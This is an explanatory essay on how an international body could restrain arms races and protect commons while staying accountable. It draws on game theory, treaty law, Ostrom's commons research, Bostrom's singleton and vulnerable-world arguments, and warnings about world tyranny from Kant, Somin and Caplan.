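# How to design a global body strong enough to restrain races and protect commons, yet still accountable

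## What would a global coordination body be for, and what forms could it take?

A global coordination body is an international institution meant to make states jointly refrain from something that none of them can safely give up alone. No existing institution does this for every danger. The United Nations Security Council tries to do it for war, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, partly does it for nuclear weapons. Proposals for further bodies usually start from one of two situations, a race or a commons.

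### Races and commons

A race is a contest in which each party takes risks it would rather avoid because it fears falling behind the others. When two rival states build missiles, for example, each would prefer to spend the money elsewhere, and neither is safer once the other has matched its purchases. Yet whichever stopped first would face a better-armed rival. The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) that such contests are costly even when they never end in war, and he lists avoiding them among the main attractions of central authority. Much of the current interest in global bodies comes from a newer race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks.

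A commons is a resource, such as a shared fishery, that many parties can use and none can easily be shut out of, and each party's use leaves less for the others. A crew that leaves fish in the water to breed bears the whole loss itself but shares the benefit with every other boat, and another boat may catch those fish the next morning. Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026) reports the latest count by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), which covers 2,665 fish stocks, an estimated 70% of the world total. The FAO classed 37.6% of them as overfished. Manuel Barange, who heads its fisheries division, told Mongabay that illegal fishing is a problem but that "insufficient management" is a bigger one. By volume, however, 72.6% of the assessed catch in 2023 came from sustainably fished stocks. Barange says this is because lucrative fish such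 as tuna attract money for management, whereas managing low-value stocks would cost more than anyone will pay. Depletion can therefore be avoided if somebody has the means and the authority to manage the stock.

### Why each side races when both would rather not

Game theorists have a standard model for this trap, the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and in early 1950 had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The name comes from a story that the mathematician Albert Tucker attached to the game, about two arrested robbers whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. For two arms builders, A and B, the payoffs might be these, with higher numbers better:

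| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A races** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and because the table is symmetrical, the same is true for B. Both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had held back.

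The trap depends only on how each player ranks the outcomes: cheating alone is best, followed by mutual restraint, then mutual racing, then holding back alone. It doesn't require malice or misunderstanding, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), each player needs to know only its own payoffs. A promise to hold back changes nothing by itself, because the player who makes it still does better by breaking it.

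A penalty can change which choice is better. Suppose the numbers measure real amounts and an authority takes more than 2 points from anyone who races. Cheating on a restrained partner now yields less than 3 and racing against a racer yields less than 0, so holding back is the better choice in both cases. If the authority catches only half of all cheats, the penalty has to exceed 4 to have the same effect on a party that weighs the odds. This is the simplest case for a coordination body. It also shows why such a body would need both verification, so that parties can check that others are keeping an agreement, and enforcement, which means imposing costs on a party that breaks the rules or physically stopping the breach. If either is weak, the other has to be stronger to compensate.

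The model is limited because it describes a single round, whereas states deal with each other for decades and can retaliate later if another cheats. How far retaliation can replace an authority has long been disputed. The ranking of the payoffs is also an assumption about what governments want. A government that preferred mutual restraint even to cheating while the other side held back would need only reassurance that the other side was restraining itself, which inspections might provide. A government that expected to win the race, and preferred that to mutual restraint, would not sign.

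Nor does a commons fit the table exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes it as only a "mild" prisoner's dilemma, for two reasons that bear on design. In the first place, total restraint is not the goal. An ocean that nobody fishes feeds nobody, so the best outcome is a limited catch, and someone has to set the limit and divide it. Parties to a race can sometimes agree on a plain prohibition, which is easier to state and to check. The other difference is that the temptation to cheat grows as more of the others comply, because a recovering stock rewards the one boat that ignores the quota. A fisheries body that succeeds will thus find its rules under more strain than before. (The arms table has a milder version of the same feature: racing gains a party 2 points against a restrained rival and only 1 against a racing one.)

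### Why states are not like citizens

Citizens constantly face such dilemmas. Any household would be better off if it stopped paying taxes while its neighbours kept paying for the roads. Most people pay anyway, in part because their government can penalise evasion, but governments have no comparable authority above them.

Thomas Hobbes gave the classic argument for a sovereign in *Leviathan* (1651), but he did not want one for the whole world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) explains that he thought a world of many states much less wretched than a world of individuals without a state, because each state at least protects the work and livelihood of its own subjects. He also thought leagues between states were lawful, and useful for as long as they lasted. A century later, Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued that by forming states to end private quarrels, people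 had started national wars that were far more terrible. Hobbes's comparison depends on how much damage states can do to one another, and nuclear weapons have made Rousseau's view more plausible.

States have treaties in place of a common government, and the law of treaties rests on consent. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the main rules. A treaty in force binds its parties, who must perform it in good faith (Article 26). It creates obligations for an outside state only if that state consents (Article 34) and expressly accepts them in writing (Article 35). Other states may not force a reluctant government to join, since a treaty obtained by the unlawful threat or use of force is void (Article 52). Members may leave on whatever terms the treaty allows. If the treaty has no exit clause, a state may withdraw only if the parties intended to permit it or the nature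 of the treaty implies such a right, and it must give at least twelve months' notice.

Treaties generally do not bind non-members, which makes it hard to restrain a race. The state most eager to race has the most reason to stay out, and its absence gives the others a reason to leave. The legal commentary *Article 34 General rule regarding third States* bases the rule on the sovereignty and independence of states but grants that it is not absolute. A treaty rule can bind non-members once it becomes customary law, the body of rules that states follow because they regard them as obligatory. Article 2 of the United Nations Charter goes further than most treaties by directing the organisation to ensure that even non-members act on the Charter's principles, so far as peace and security require. Still, any new body would have to begin with the consent of states.

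### The range of possible bodies

Consent can create institutions of very different strength. The table arranges them roughly by power.

| Form | What it may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | Debate and recommend | UN General Assembly |
| Standard-setter | Write common rules for states to apply | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) |
| Inspectorate | Check sites and records, report breaches | IAEA |
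| Operator | Own and run the dangerous technology itself | Atomic Development Authority, a proposal made after the Second World War |
| Council with coercive powers | Order sanctions or force | UN Security Council |
| World government | Make and enforce law for all humanity | None has existed |

A forum such as the United Nations General Assembly can do little more than discuss and recommend. Every member has one vote, and Articles 10 to 14 of the UN Charter let the Assembly discuss almost anything within the Charter's scope and make recommendations. It must refer any question of peace and security that needs action to the Security Council. A standard-setter can write a common rule for governments to adopt, and an inspectorate can check whether they follow it, but neither can make a government comply. This is the usual complaint about the IAEA, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*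 (2025) notes that critics regularly cite the agency's enforcement record against plans to copy it.

An operator tries to remove temptation by holding the dangerous technology itself, so that no state has an innocent reason to run its own. The proposed Atomic Development Authority would have held dangerous nuclear technology for this purpose. The IAEA's nuclear fuel bank is a similar but smaller arrangement that exists today. Shared laboratories such as CERN, the European particle physics centre, resemble operators because states fund and run them jointly, but CERN has no monopoly.

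The Security Council has supranational power, which is the power to bind member states, or people within them, without each state's consent to each decision. This is compatible with the consent rule because a state agrees on joining to carry out decisions it may later dislike (Article 25). The Council may determine that a threat to peace exists, order members to cut trade, transport and communications with the offender, and take military action if those measures fail. Such a decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and the agreement of all five permanent members: China, France, Russia (which holds the Soviet Union's seat), the United Kingdom and the United States.

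These powers are very large on paper, but the Council depends on its members for the means to use them. The Charter's drafters expected states to sign agreements placing troops at its disposal, but the UN has no armed forces of its own. According to the United Nations' *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace*, the Council instead authorises peacekeeping operations, multinational forces or regional organisations to use force. The Abbé de Saint-Pierre had already proposed relying on members' armies in 1713. He wanted a permanent congress of European princes to settle their disputes, with all the members taking up arms, at common expense, against any prince who defied it.

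A world government would unite all humankind under one political authority. Dante wanted that authority to be a single emperor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most modern advocates instead seek gradual changes to global institutions, leading towards a world federation, without dismantling existing states wholesale.

Real organisations do not fit neatly into one row. The IAEA both sets standards and inspects, and the UN contains both a forum and a council. Writers on AI, who were still calling for an international institution in 2026, have likewise combined functions from different rows. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight functions. Four concern the technology itself: safety research, building expert consensus, developing advanced AI and spreading access to it. The other four concern rules: setting standards,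 helping states apply them, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. The list does not include ordering sanctions or force. The paper spreads these functions across four institutions, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* raises the related possibility that many overlapping bodies will govern AI, with no single one in charge.

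### Where a singleton fits

The most extreme form often discussed is the singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Bostrom writes that this agency's powers include the ability to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and to effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

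Bostrom intends "singleton" to be a much broader and more abstract concept than world government. A democratic world republic could be a singleton, and so could a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. A moral code with no officials could also be one, if it spread everywhere and its followers reliably favoured one another over everyone else. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach, and a world government too weak to put down a rebellion presumably would not be one either.

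The table of forms sorts institutions by what they are permitted to do, while "singleton" describes a result in which one agency decides and nobody can successfully challenge it. The Security Council is far from this because it cannot tax, it has no troops, and any one of five governments can block it. An operator with a secure monopoly on superintelligence might come much closer, even if its founding treaty gave it a modest title and few duties.

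### Two tests

James Madison faced this problem on a smaller scale in February 1788, when he was defending the proposed constitution of the United States. He argued in *The Federalist 51* that those who frame a government must first enable it to control the governed and then "oblige it to controul itself". A global coordination body can be judged by the same two tests.

*Can the body stop a determined violator?* Most rules restrain a government that values its reputation. This test concerns governments, powerful or weak, that are willing to hide their activities, suffer sanctions or leave the treaty. The Security Council can act forcefully against a small country but not against a permanent member, because that member may vote on sanctions against itself and so veto them.

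*Can someone stop the body?* Others need to be able to block a bad decision in advance and to hold the body accountable, which means demanding reasons, judging its conduct by known standards and imposing a penalty. A veto allows only its holders to block decisions, and it does not make the body accountable.

A forum fails the first test but easily passes the second, since it does hardly anything that would need stopping. Critics fear that a world government would do the reverse. It is hard to pass both. Madison thought that the main control on a government was its dependence on the people, with divided powers and rival ambitions as additional precautions. A global body would have no electorate of its own unless its founders created one, so it would have to rely more on the additional precautions. Madison also saw a "double security" in dividing power between the federal government and the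 states, each able to check the other. A global body would start with plenty of this security, since its member countries would keep their own armies, budgets and borders. But a country determined to break the rules would use these same powers to keep inspectors out.

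## Does collective restraint need a single authority?

If rival states could restrain one another without an authority above them, a global body would need very little power and would be easy to hold accountable. Thomas Hobbes made the classic argument that individuals cannot restrain one another without such an authority. The biologist Garrett Hardin made the same argument about people who share a resource, and Nick Bostrom made it about the whole world. Field studies and game theory contradict the argument in many cases, but not all.

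### From Hobbes to Hardin

Hobbes argues in *Leviathan* that people are equal enough that even the weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or with the help of others, so strength makes nobody safe. Two people who want the same thing and cannot both have it become enemies, and each has a reason to strike first. Hobbes thinks this distrust pushes even modest people to seek power, because some of their neighbours enjoy conquest and people who only defend themselves will not last long.

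For Hobbes, people are at war as long as they know that others are willing to fight and have no assurance to the contrary, even if no one is fighting. He compares war to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. By that definition, two countries in an arms race are already at war.

Hobbes argues that to escape conflict, everyone must give up the liberty of doing whatever they judge necessary for their own safety. But nobody has reason to go first, because a person who gave it up alone would "expose himself to prey". Promises do not solve this, because people keep their word mainly from fear of the consequences of breaking it. They therefore need a common power that can make them fear those consequences. In the chapter *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Common-Wealth*, Hobbes adds that people accept this restraint, despite their love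 of liberty, because they foresee that it will preserve them.

Hobbes described kings as standing in the "posture of gladiators", with forts, guns and spies along their frontiers. But he did not extend his argument for a sovereign to states, because each already protects the livelihood of its subjects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits him with first stating that a world state is unnecessary. States in 1651 were also less equal than individuals. Hobbes thought the weakest person could kill the strongest by stealth, but no small principality could destroy a great kingdom that way. A weapon that made this possible would put states in the position of Hobbes's individuals.

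*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) describes a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal receives all the proceeds, worth nearly +1, but bears only a fraction of −1 because everyone shares the damage from overgrazing. He therefore keeps adding animals, and so does everybody else. Suppose ten herdsmen use a pasture so crowded that each extra animal does 2 points of damage. The owner gains 1 and bears 0.2, so adding the animal leaves him 0.8 better off than not adding it, whatever the others do. But when all ten add an animal, each gains 1 and bears 2, so each ends up 1 point worse off than if none had.

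Fences can solve this problem for land but not for air or water, so Hardin wanted laws or taxes that make it cheaper to treat waste than to dump it. His general remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected". One of his examples was the parking meter, which lets drivers stay as long as they like but makes a long stay expensive. He admitted that such arrangements might be unjust but thought injustice preferable to ruin.

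Hardin's formula is hard to apply between states because it assumes a community whose majority can already bind the minority. A town can outvote a driver who dislikes parking meters and then fine him, but a treaty does not bind a state that refuses to join. A supranational authority would first have to create such a community among states.

States have sometimes used the other remedy, property. The economist Scott Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, describes how Iceland extended its claim to the surrounding fishery to 12 miles in 1958, 50 miles in 1972 and 200 miles in 1975. Other states eventually accepted the claim, and Iceland managed the fishery better once it could keep foreign boats out. Such zones have put most of the world's commercial fisheries under national control without a world authority imposing them. They help little with fish that migrate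 or pollution that spreads.

### Bostrom's case for a singleton

Bostrom argues that a singleton could solve coordination problems that may have no solution in a world of many independent powers. His first example is arms races. His second is a race to colonise space that would burn up the "cosmic commons", an outcome that the economist Robin Hanson has modelled. The reasoning resembles Hardin's about the shared pasture, because settlers who conserved the resources around one star would lose the next to rivals who had spent theirs on speed. Bostrom also lists extreme inequality, for instance if one state used a decisive lead in superintelligence to harm everyone else, and evolutionary pressures that end in a world nobody would want. He grants that a state with such a lead might itself become the singleton, but he hopes that one formed beforehand would share the benefits more fairly.

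Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the strongest modern case for a single authority. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, and no reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation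 as harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade.

He sorts the possible vulnerabilities by how the harm comes about.

| Vulnerability | Illustration | What might prevent disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1: mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Nuclear bombs that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery | Extremely effective policing in every state, and global governance to compel reluctant states |
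| Type-2a: powerful actors have incentives to cause mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that leaves the victim unable to reply | Global governance |
| Type-2b: very many actors each do slight damage that adds up | Warming of 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C | Global governance, usually with ordinary policing |
| Type-0: a technology carries a hidden and fatal risk | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Greater caution by everyone able to use the technology |

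Bostrom arrives at policing and global governance by ruling out the alternatives. He thinks halting all technological development would itself be a catastrophe, although he favours slowing especially dangerous work. Changing people's motives would do little against a Type-1 vulnerability, because a handful of killers might be enough to cause a disaster. He thinks halving their number would plausibly cut the risk by only 5 or 10%. He also warns against waiting until a danger is obvious, since states may need decades to agree on an institution and may get much less warning than that.

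Bostrom treats the truth of the hypothesis as an open question. He considers the drawbacks of the powers he describes well known and says almost nothing about them. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and stresses the dangers of relying too much on governance. Bostrom defines strong global governance as the capacity to solve the gravest coordination problems reliably, so it would solve them by definition. It does not follow that the capacity must belong to one agency. He asks for no power over the many other matters on which states disagree, and any arrangement that worked would satisfy his argument.

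### Restraint through repeated dealings

Retaliation is the obvious alternative to an authority. The two arms builders in the prisoner's dilemma could meet repeatedly, with the same payoffs each round. Each gets 3 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The number d, between 0 and 1, is the weight a government gives to the next round compared with the present one. A government has a low d if it is impatient or doubts that the dealings will continue.

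Suppose each side holds back until it sees the other race, and then races for ever. Game theorists call this strategy the grim trigger. The two choices are worth:

- holding back: 3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3/(1 − d)
- cheating now: 5 + d + d² + … = 5 + d/(1 − d)

Multiplying both by (1 − d) shows that holding back is at least as good as cheating when 3 ≥ 5 − 4d, so d must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. The top of the fraction is what a government gains in the round when it cheats, and the bottom is how far its payoff then falls once the other side retaliates. Two governments that give the next round at least half the weight of this one can therefore restrain each other without an authority above them.

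This assumes that each side discovers a breach after one round. If cheating goes unseen for k rounds, the cheater collects 5 in each of them before punishment begins. The condition becomes 3 ≥ 5 − 4dᵏ, so dᵏ must be at least 0.5.

| Rounds before discovery (k) | Lowest d at which restraint holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.93 |

If a round lasts a year, a government with a d of 0.8 will keep an agreement when it expects others to uncover a secret programme within three years, but will cheat if it thinks it can hide the programme for four. Better information therefore partly replaces the enforcement that Hobbes assigned to the sovereign, and a body that only inspected and reported could supply that information.

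Restraint is possible above the threshold but not certain, because two sides that both expect racing will keep racing at any value of d. The grim trigger is a dangerous policy, since one false alarm would end cooperation for good. A milder version, which punishes a breach with two rounds of racing and then returns to restraint, tolerates errors better but raises the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.62. A single round of punishment never suffices with these payoffs, because the cheat gains 2 points immediately and loses 2 points later, when they count for less.

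### Commons that govern themselves

Real communities restrain themselves without a ruler, and by gentler means than the grim trigger. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel economics prize, spent decades studying how they do it. She and her colleagues screened over 500 case studies of shared resources and coded those with enough detail. Of 44 groups of inshore fishers, 33 had their own informal rules about who could fish where and how, and the government managed none of them. Among 47 irrigation systems, 18 of the 25 run by farmers performed well, a higher share than among those run by government agencies. In a larger comparison in Nepal, which grew to 229 irrigation systems, farmer-run systems tended to grow more rice, share water more equally and stay in better repair than government-run ones.

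Ostrom looked for specific rules that explained success and gave up, because the rules differed too much from place to place. What the long-lasting systems had in common was more general, and she called these features design principles:

1. Users know who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and costs are in proportion to benefits.
3. Most of those affected can take part in changing the rules.
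4. The monitors are users, or answer to them.
5. Penalties start very low and rise for repeat offenders.
6. Disputes go quickly to a cheap local forum.
7. The government recognises the users' right to make rules.
8. Where the resource is part of a larger system, governance has several nested layers.

A later review by Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás covered more than 100 studies of these principles, and about two-thirds supported them. Ostrom's team found no case of users relying on the grim trigger.

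Laboratory experiments help explain why. Ostrom, Roy Gardner and James Walker gave groups of eight people tokens to invest, either at a fixed return or in a shared resource that paid less as the group put more into it. A group would earn the most by putting a total of 36 tokens into the shared resource, but standard game theory predicted it would put in 64. Participants who could not communicate did even worse than predicted. Once they could talk face to face, they earned far more, although nothing forced them to keep their promises. Groups that also chose to adopt their own system of fines earned 90% of the best possible return, net of fines.

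A limit imposed by an outside authority can restrain people less than discussion among themselves. In a similar experiment in rural Colombia, researchers let users of local forests in five villages discuss their choices. In five other villages, they announced an official limit, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection in each round and a fine for exceeding it. The villagers under the limit took more from the forest than those who had talked. At those odds, a fine would have to exceed sixteen times the gain from cheating to make cheating unprofitable on average.

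These findings refute Hardin's claim that freedom in a commons must bring ruin to all, but they apply less well to states. The fishers and farmers usually lived under governments that made some of the rules and kept the general peace, and the seventh principle assumes such a government. Neighbours also see one another's boats and ditches every day. *Revisiting the Commons* (Ostrom, Burger and colleagues) counts large resources that depend on international cooperation, such as shared river basins and marine ecosystems, among the hardest cases. *Challenge of Common Pool Resources* (Ostrom, 2008) likewise reports that effective governance has been harder to establish globally than locally.

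### Treaties that enforce themselves

At that larger scale, no third party can enforce an agreement. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) built models of treaties that survive only if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. His 1995 report for the FAO, *The economics of international agreements*, includes a worked example.

Each of N identical countries chooses how much pollution to cut. A country's net benefit is wQ − cq²/2, where Q is the total cut by all countries, q is its own cut, and w and c set the size of benefits and costs. A country acting alone cuts w/c because it counts only its own benefit. If all cooperated, each would count everyone's benefit and cut N times as much. Treaty members choose the cut that is best for them as a group. In the FAO example there are ten countries, with w = 10 and c = 0.25.

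| Countries in the treaty | Net benefit to each member | Net benefit to each outsider | World total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 9 | 16,600 | 32,600 | 182,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

With two members, an outsider gets 4,600 and would get the same as the third member, so it loses nothing by joining. With three members, an outsider gets 6,200 but would get only 5,600 as the fourth, so it stays out. A treaty of all ten would not last either, because each member could raise its benefit from 20,000 to 32,600 by leaving. The treaty ends up with three members and achieves about 12% of the possible gain.

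The number three comes from this formula. With other formulas, the stable treaty can include anywhere from no countries to all of them. In one variant, each further cut brings a smaller benefit. Many countries may sign in this case, but when the total number of countries is large, they do so only if full cooperation would achieve very little more than countries would achieve acting separately. This is because members punish a country that leaves by cutting less themselves. When one country among many leaves, the others have an interest in cutting only slightly less, so the country that left saves more than it loses from the punishment.

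Repeated interaction supports less cooperation than the two-player calculation suggests. In theory, the grim trigger deters cheating because both sides are committed to racing forever after a breach. Real governments can renegotiate, and after a breach they would all gain by forgiving it, so a government tempted to cheat has reason to doubt the threat. Barrett finds that when three or more parties can renegotiate, full cooperation may be impossible. He adds that cooperation is often hardest when it would achieve most, because the temptation to cheat is then greatest and the penalties have to be severe. States may sign only treaties that require what they were willing to do anyway, so their good record of compliance is weaker evidence for cooperation than it seems.

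In the final chapter, the FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, Barrett compares the theory with actual treaties. The great success was the North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911, between the United States, Russia, Japan and Britain, which signed for Canada. It banned the wasteful hunting of seals at sea and compensated Canada and Japan with a share of the pelts taken on land. If a violation went unresolved, any party could end the agreement, and free hunting would resume nine months later. This threat was close to a grim trigger, and it was credible among four parties that all stood to lose if the treaty ended. Most fisheries treaties had more members and weaker duties. Barrett quotes Lynton Caldwell's 1984 verdict that, apart from the fur seal convention, the conservation agreements negotiated before 1970 had plausibly made no significant difference. The Montreal Protocol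 on the ozone layer looks like an exception, though Barrett suspects that it added little to what its members would have done alone.

Barrett's model assumes that countries are identical and can influence each other only through their own pollution cuts, so its result does not always hold. Trade penalties, payments and reputation can all bring more countries into a treaty. Still, the result suggests that agreements among a handful of states are much more likely to succeed than agreements among 190. This is mildly encouraging for arms races, because usually only a few states can compete in them; Bostrom counted nine with nuclear weapons.

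### When one breach decides everything

Retaliation works only if the victim can still retaliate. Suppose a cheat is not caught in time, wins the race for good, and from then on gets 5 in every round while the loser gets 0. Secret racing is then worth 5/(1 − d) and restraint only 3/(1 − d), so racing is the better choice at every value of d. This is the earlier formula with k infinite, which makes d to the power k zero.

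Early detection can deter a breach. Let p be the chance that the other side discovers the breach after one round, before it succeeds, and responds by racing from then on. Restraint then holds only if p × d is at least 0.5. With the modest prize assumed so far, even a government that cares almost as much about the distant future as about today (d close to 1) must expect at least an even chance of discovery to hold back. If permanent victory were worth 21 points a round, the same government would have to expect discovery about 90% of the time.

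Fear, like greed, can push rivals to take risks they would rather avoid. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations showed that it would not. Bostrom asks what would have happened if the calculations had left a 1% chance of ending all life and ten more years of study could have settled the matter. The leaders of the American bomb project would presumably have preferred that everyone wait. But they would have feared that Germany would not, and might have gone ahead with the test for that reason.

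The Cold War is evidence that such a situation can change without any authority above the rivals. Bostrom notes that American war plans leaned more towards a pre-emptive strike in a crisis before the mid-1960s, when both superpowers acquired a fairly secure ability to strike back. Missile submarines helped especially, because an attacker could not hope to find them all. Once a first strike could no longer win outright, deterrence by retaliation became workable. Scholars still dispute how much of the peace was luck, so it is only weak evidence that doing without a central power was safe.

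### Which problems need central power

The answer depends on whether others can see a breach in time to respond, and whether their response would hurt the offender enough.

| Problem | What restraint needs |
|---|---|
| A local fishery or irrigation system | Rules and monitors that the users choose themselves |
| An arms race in which each side could still answer a breach | Reliable inspection and a believable threat to resume racing |
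| Overfishing or pollution involving many states | Payments or penalties that make membership worthwhile |
| A race that one hidden breach could win for good | Early detection and the power to stop a breach before it succeeds |
| Mass destruction within the reach of small groups | Effective policing everywhere, with no state free to opt out |

The case for supranational power is strongest where small groups could cause mass destruction, because one state that refused to police its territory would endanger all the others, and treaty law allows any state to refuse. The need is weaker for overfishing and pollution, because member states can agree to reward those that join and penalise those that stay out, with a common institution to keep the records.

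It is harder to tell whether restraining a race to superintelligence requires a single authority. Bostrom considers a singleton a plausible outcome if one party gains a decisive lead in AI, and retaliation would then be useless. If rivals could catch up or strike back, inspection and repeated dealings might be enough. Nobody can be sure in advance which is true, and a government that guesses wrong may be unable to correct the mistake. That uncertainty is a reason to prepare the power to stop a breach.

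Several states could share the power to enforce an agreement. Under the fur seal treaty, officials of each member could board another member's ship on reasonable suspicion, without an order from a central agency. They could then seize the ship and arrest the crew if they found cause to believe it had broken the ban. A mistaken search did little harm, and a sealing ship could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. When the suspect is a great power and the evidence is uncertain, rivals acting on their own judgement could start the war that the agreement was meant to avert. They would need a common procedure for deciding whether a breach has occurred and who may act on it, which is the hardest part of enforcement to leave to each state.

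## What could go wrong if such a body had real power?

A body strong enough to stop a determined violator could do great harm itself, in at least four ways. Its rulers could become tyrants. A strong member could capture it and use it for that member's own ends. Its officials could gradually extend their powers because the members cannot watch them closely enough. Even a body without these faults could make a mistake and apply it everywhere.

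### Kant's "soulless despotism"

Immanuel Kant gave the best-known warning in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795). He preferred many separate states, even at some risk of war, to a "universal monarchy" in which one power outgrows the rest and absorbs them. He wrote that laws lose their force as a government's range expands, and that a "soulless despotism" destroys the seed of good and then decays into anarchy. He thus feared that a world government would be too powerful to resist and too remote to govern well. Yet in the same essay he wrote that reason requires states to give up their lawless freedom and form a world republic.

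Scholars disagree about whether Kant thought that any world state would tend towards despotism. Pauline Kleingeld, in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004), argues that he did not. She thinks he was warning against an empire that swallows its neighbours, and that his long-term ideal remained a voluntary federation with coercive powers. Kant thought that even a bad state would be an improvement for people living without one, since they have no laws to lose. But states already have laws, and a despotic union could destroy the freedoms that the better ones protect. Kleingeld thinks Kant objected more to the fact that forcing states together overrides a people's right to make its own laws, even when it is meant for their good. He therefore wanted to begin with a league that states would join freely. Arthur Ripstein also connects Kant's warning about despotism with the way a world state might arise,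 and reads it as a rejection of colonialism.

Fang (2024), in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, rejects both readings. Kant accepted that most states began in violence, and he called a state despotic if its ruler now treats his private will as the public will. According to Fang, Kant relied on an informed public, free to criticise, to restrain rulers, and a world state would weaken that restraint. Decisions about the whole world are so distant and abstract that most people could not see how they were affected and would lose interest. With no rival states to fear, a world ruler would also have less reason to leave people free. Kant thought the danger of war moderated despotism, because a state needs wealth to be strong and enterprise needs freedom.

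Kant's text partly supports each side. His stated reason is size, which has nothing to do with how a state was formed, and this favours Fang. But he describes a merger under one dominant power, and Kleingeld points out that Kant did not criticise the American states for forming a federation. Fang's claim about public interest is plausible but hard to test. He cites a review which found that political participation falls as communities grow, but the review compared municipalities, which are a poor guide to a population of billions.

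If Kleingeld is right, a founding treaty could largely meet Kant's objection through free consent and a federal structure. On Fang's view, though, even a republic that every state joined willingly would need some substitute for foreign rivals and an attentive public.

### Why a world tyranny might last

Many states have bad governments, but Bostrom lists several ways in which other states limit the damage. Competitors may overtake a state that stagnates, and foreign armies may intervene. People may emigrate, technology may arrive from abroad, and a flourishing neighbour may inspire reform or revolution. None of this would help under a bad singleton. Bostrom writes that "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad", and adds that surveillance and mind control might let it prevent every internal challenge, in which case it could last for ever.

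The legal scholar Ilya Somin, in an essay for the Cato Institute, opposes a world state mainly because nobody could leave it. A single voter almost never changes the result of an election, so most voters have little reason to study policy. Someone choosing where to live has good reason to learn about the alternatives, because that decision counts. Somin supports open borders and grants that a world state might remove barriers to migration between its own regions, though many existing governments restrict movement even within their borders.

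Somin also argues that a small yearly risk of dictatorship adds up. If a democratic world government had a 1% chance of becoming a dictatorship each year, the chance over a century would be 63%. Somin's figure of 37% is actually the chance that it would remain a democracy throughout (0.99^100), so the correction strengthens his argument. The 1% is only an illustration, and he thinks the true risk could be higher because most of the world's people have little or no experience of stable democracy.

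How long a dictatorship lasts matters as much as how often one begins. If each democracy has a 1% chance of falling each year, and each dictatorship has a 4% chance of ending, partly because of outside pressure, then in the long run about a fifth of states will be dictatorships at any time. A single world government would face no outside pressure. If it had the same 1% risk of becoming a dictatorship, but only a 0.1% chance each year of ceasing to be one, the world would spend about 91% of its time under dictatorship in the long run.

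In a chapter excerpted on Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan explains why a world dictatorship might be so hard to end. He observes that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Military defeat destroyed Nazi Germany within thirteen years, while the Soviet Union and China became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. He concludes that a regime's survival depends mainly on succession. A totalitarian state with freer rivals must either expose its future leaders to foreign ideas, which weaken their commitment, or fall dangerously far behind. A totalitarian world government would have no such rivals, so it would not face this dilemma.

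Caplan later estimated, in a passage he quoted on Econlib (2008), a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. He calls the figure a guess and says he has never lost sleep over the prospect. Three regimes are a small sample, and since all of them had rivals, they cannot show how long a regime without rivals would last. The absence of rivals might even make such a government slightly harder to establish, since, as one reader of the 2005 post replied, an aspiring world despot would have no foreign enemy to use as an excuse for taking extraordinary powers.

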